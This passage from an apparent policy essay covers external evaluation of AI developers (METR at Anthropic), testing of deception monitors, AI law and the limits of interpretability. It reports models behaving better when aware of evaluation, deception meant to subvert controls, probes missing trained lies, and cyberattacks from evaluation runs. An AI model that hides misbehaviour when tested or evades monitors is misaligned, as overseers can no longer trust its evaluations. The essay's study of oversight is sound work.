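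The terms did allow disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Evaluators who work inside the company could go further. Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in September, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its start on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings,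 and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier, whose members will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

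Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, and doesn't mention activations. METR might be able to use interpretability tools if Anthropic's risk teams do. But the restriction on architecture could make it hard to repeat a probe result, which requires knowing at least which layer the probe reads.

An evaluator could test a deception monitor without seeing the model's weights or architecture. The evaluator would write prompts designed to elicit false statements that it could check, and the company would run them and return the replies with the monitor's scores. The evaluator would label the replies before looking at the scores, then calculate recall and the false-positive rate at a threshold the company had fixed in advance. This would replace the company's figures with independent ones where labels exist, but it would reveal little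 about hidden goals, which are just as hard for an outsider to label.

Preparing for outside review can also expose a company's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which its models might have reached the internet, but missed some from evaluations that did have internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained the last of the four attacks on real systems.

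### The limits of an invited reviewer

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to rule itself out if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, although the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

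Gyges wrote his criticism in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of it, because METR can now warn the public even if Anthropic objects. But METR still has no power to stop a release. Unlike a bank supervisor, who represents a regulator with legal powers, METR depends on the company's continued cooperation. If METR found that a deception monitor didn't work, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic would still decide whether to keep using the model.

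### Legal duties

The main AI laws require documents, tests and incident reports, but none obliges a company to produce evidence from activations.

The EU AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an employer that uses such software will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs. The acceptance test similarly calls for a named person and records. The software's provider will have to enable the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly. The Act mentions interpretation tools for this purpose, but a provider could probably comply by giving clear instructions and an honest account of the system's limits.

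Applicants will often also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. Amodei noted in 2025 that legal requirements to explain decisions keep opaque models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessment. A list of active features, offered as an explanation, could mislead an applicant as badly as a model's invented reasons, because the most active features often have little effect on the answer.

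The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how developers can comply, including by using outside evaluators. The European Commission can also request access to a model through its interface or other technical means, including its source code. This power comes closest to letting a regulator look inside a model, but it doesn't require developers to build probes or find features.

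California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. For example, they must report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An internal signal could help a developer notice such a case, but the developer has to report what the model did. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires published safety plans and incident reports.

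In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor could then examine internal evidence if the company offered it.

Federal legislation may weaken current state laws. thezvi discusses a draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in autumn 2026, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. He thought it was stronger than a similar proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI system. By thezvi's account, Amodei replied to Calvin, agreeing that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and pointing out that it had played a key role in passing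 SB 53 and that he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases.

### Should the law require a "brain scan"?

Amodei makes the strongest claims for interpretability as an oversight tool in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked.

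He argues that behaviour alone is unreliable evidence when testing for deception. He compares behavioural tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but isn't a dependable way to find out. This is a good reason to want internal evidence, but it doesn't show that current readouts provide it. The probes that performed worst on trained lies had access to the same activations that such a scan would examine.

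Amodei set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems. Missing the 2027 goal wouldn't refute that longer-term forecast, but it would matter to anyone planning safeguards that depend on the tool being ready.

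Despite his optimism, Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This still seems sensible, because if regulators demanded a feature for deception today, a company could comply by finding one that had the right label but stayed inactive when the model lied. A disclosure rule would be more useful if it also covered failures, such as the share of known lies that a probe missed.

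### Partial understanding and full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted over the past year from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where partial understanding is useful. It measures progress with proxy tasks, whose measurable results would count as evidence of progress towards the real goal.

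The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the model's evaluation awareness. The researchers didn't have to understand the whole model to discover that the tests had stopped working.

This is a strong case for using partial methods in audits, but the 8% shouldn't be read as the rate at which the model misbehaves with customers, because the steering only partly solved the problem. The team's name for its approach is a reminder that success on a proxy is informative only to the extent that the proxy matches what it stands for.

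The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately its SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and now considers this a tactical mistake. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs for particular tasks, including the probe comparison in which ordinary probes did better on unfamiliar data.

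Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has come to doubt the more ambitious aim. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he doesn't expect researchers to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" some people want. He still thinks the field has achieved useful things, so his doubts are a stronger reason not to treat interpretability as proof of safety than not to use it to find faults.

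Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result, and worries that a verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

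These objections matter more to a research programme than to a company. A laboratory can reasonably spend years on a theory of how models represent beliefs, which might eventually solve the labelling problem that holds back deception monitors. A company deciding whether to deploy a model this month needs a measured improvement over its current safeguards. But yogesh's warning about invented thoughts also applies to the company, because a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong.

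### From reading a model to governing it

Even a perfect detector wouldn't ensure that anyone acted on its results. Anthropic released the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5 knowing that this version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. A better detector might have shown the difference in alignment more clearly, but people would still have had to weigh that difference against usability.

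David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, makes a broader version of this argument in a resignation statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that fixing this will take a change in their culture as well as specific rules or new laws. thezvi agrees and adds that people determined to get around a rule will find a way.

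A company could evade the acceptance test in similar ways, by choosing an easy tolerance, testing on convenient cases, or naming a responsible person whose pay depends on the launch. Outside reviewers can catch some of this if they see the records and can publish what they find. To give the responsible person real authority, the company could announce in advance which result would stop a release and commit to publicly explaining any decision to release anyway.
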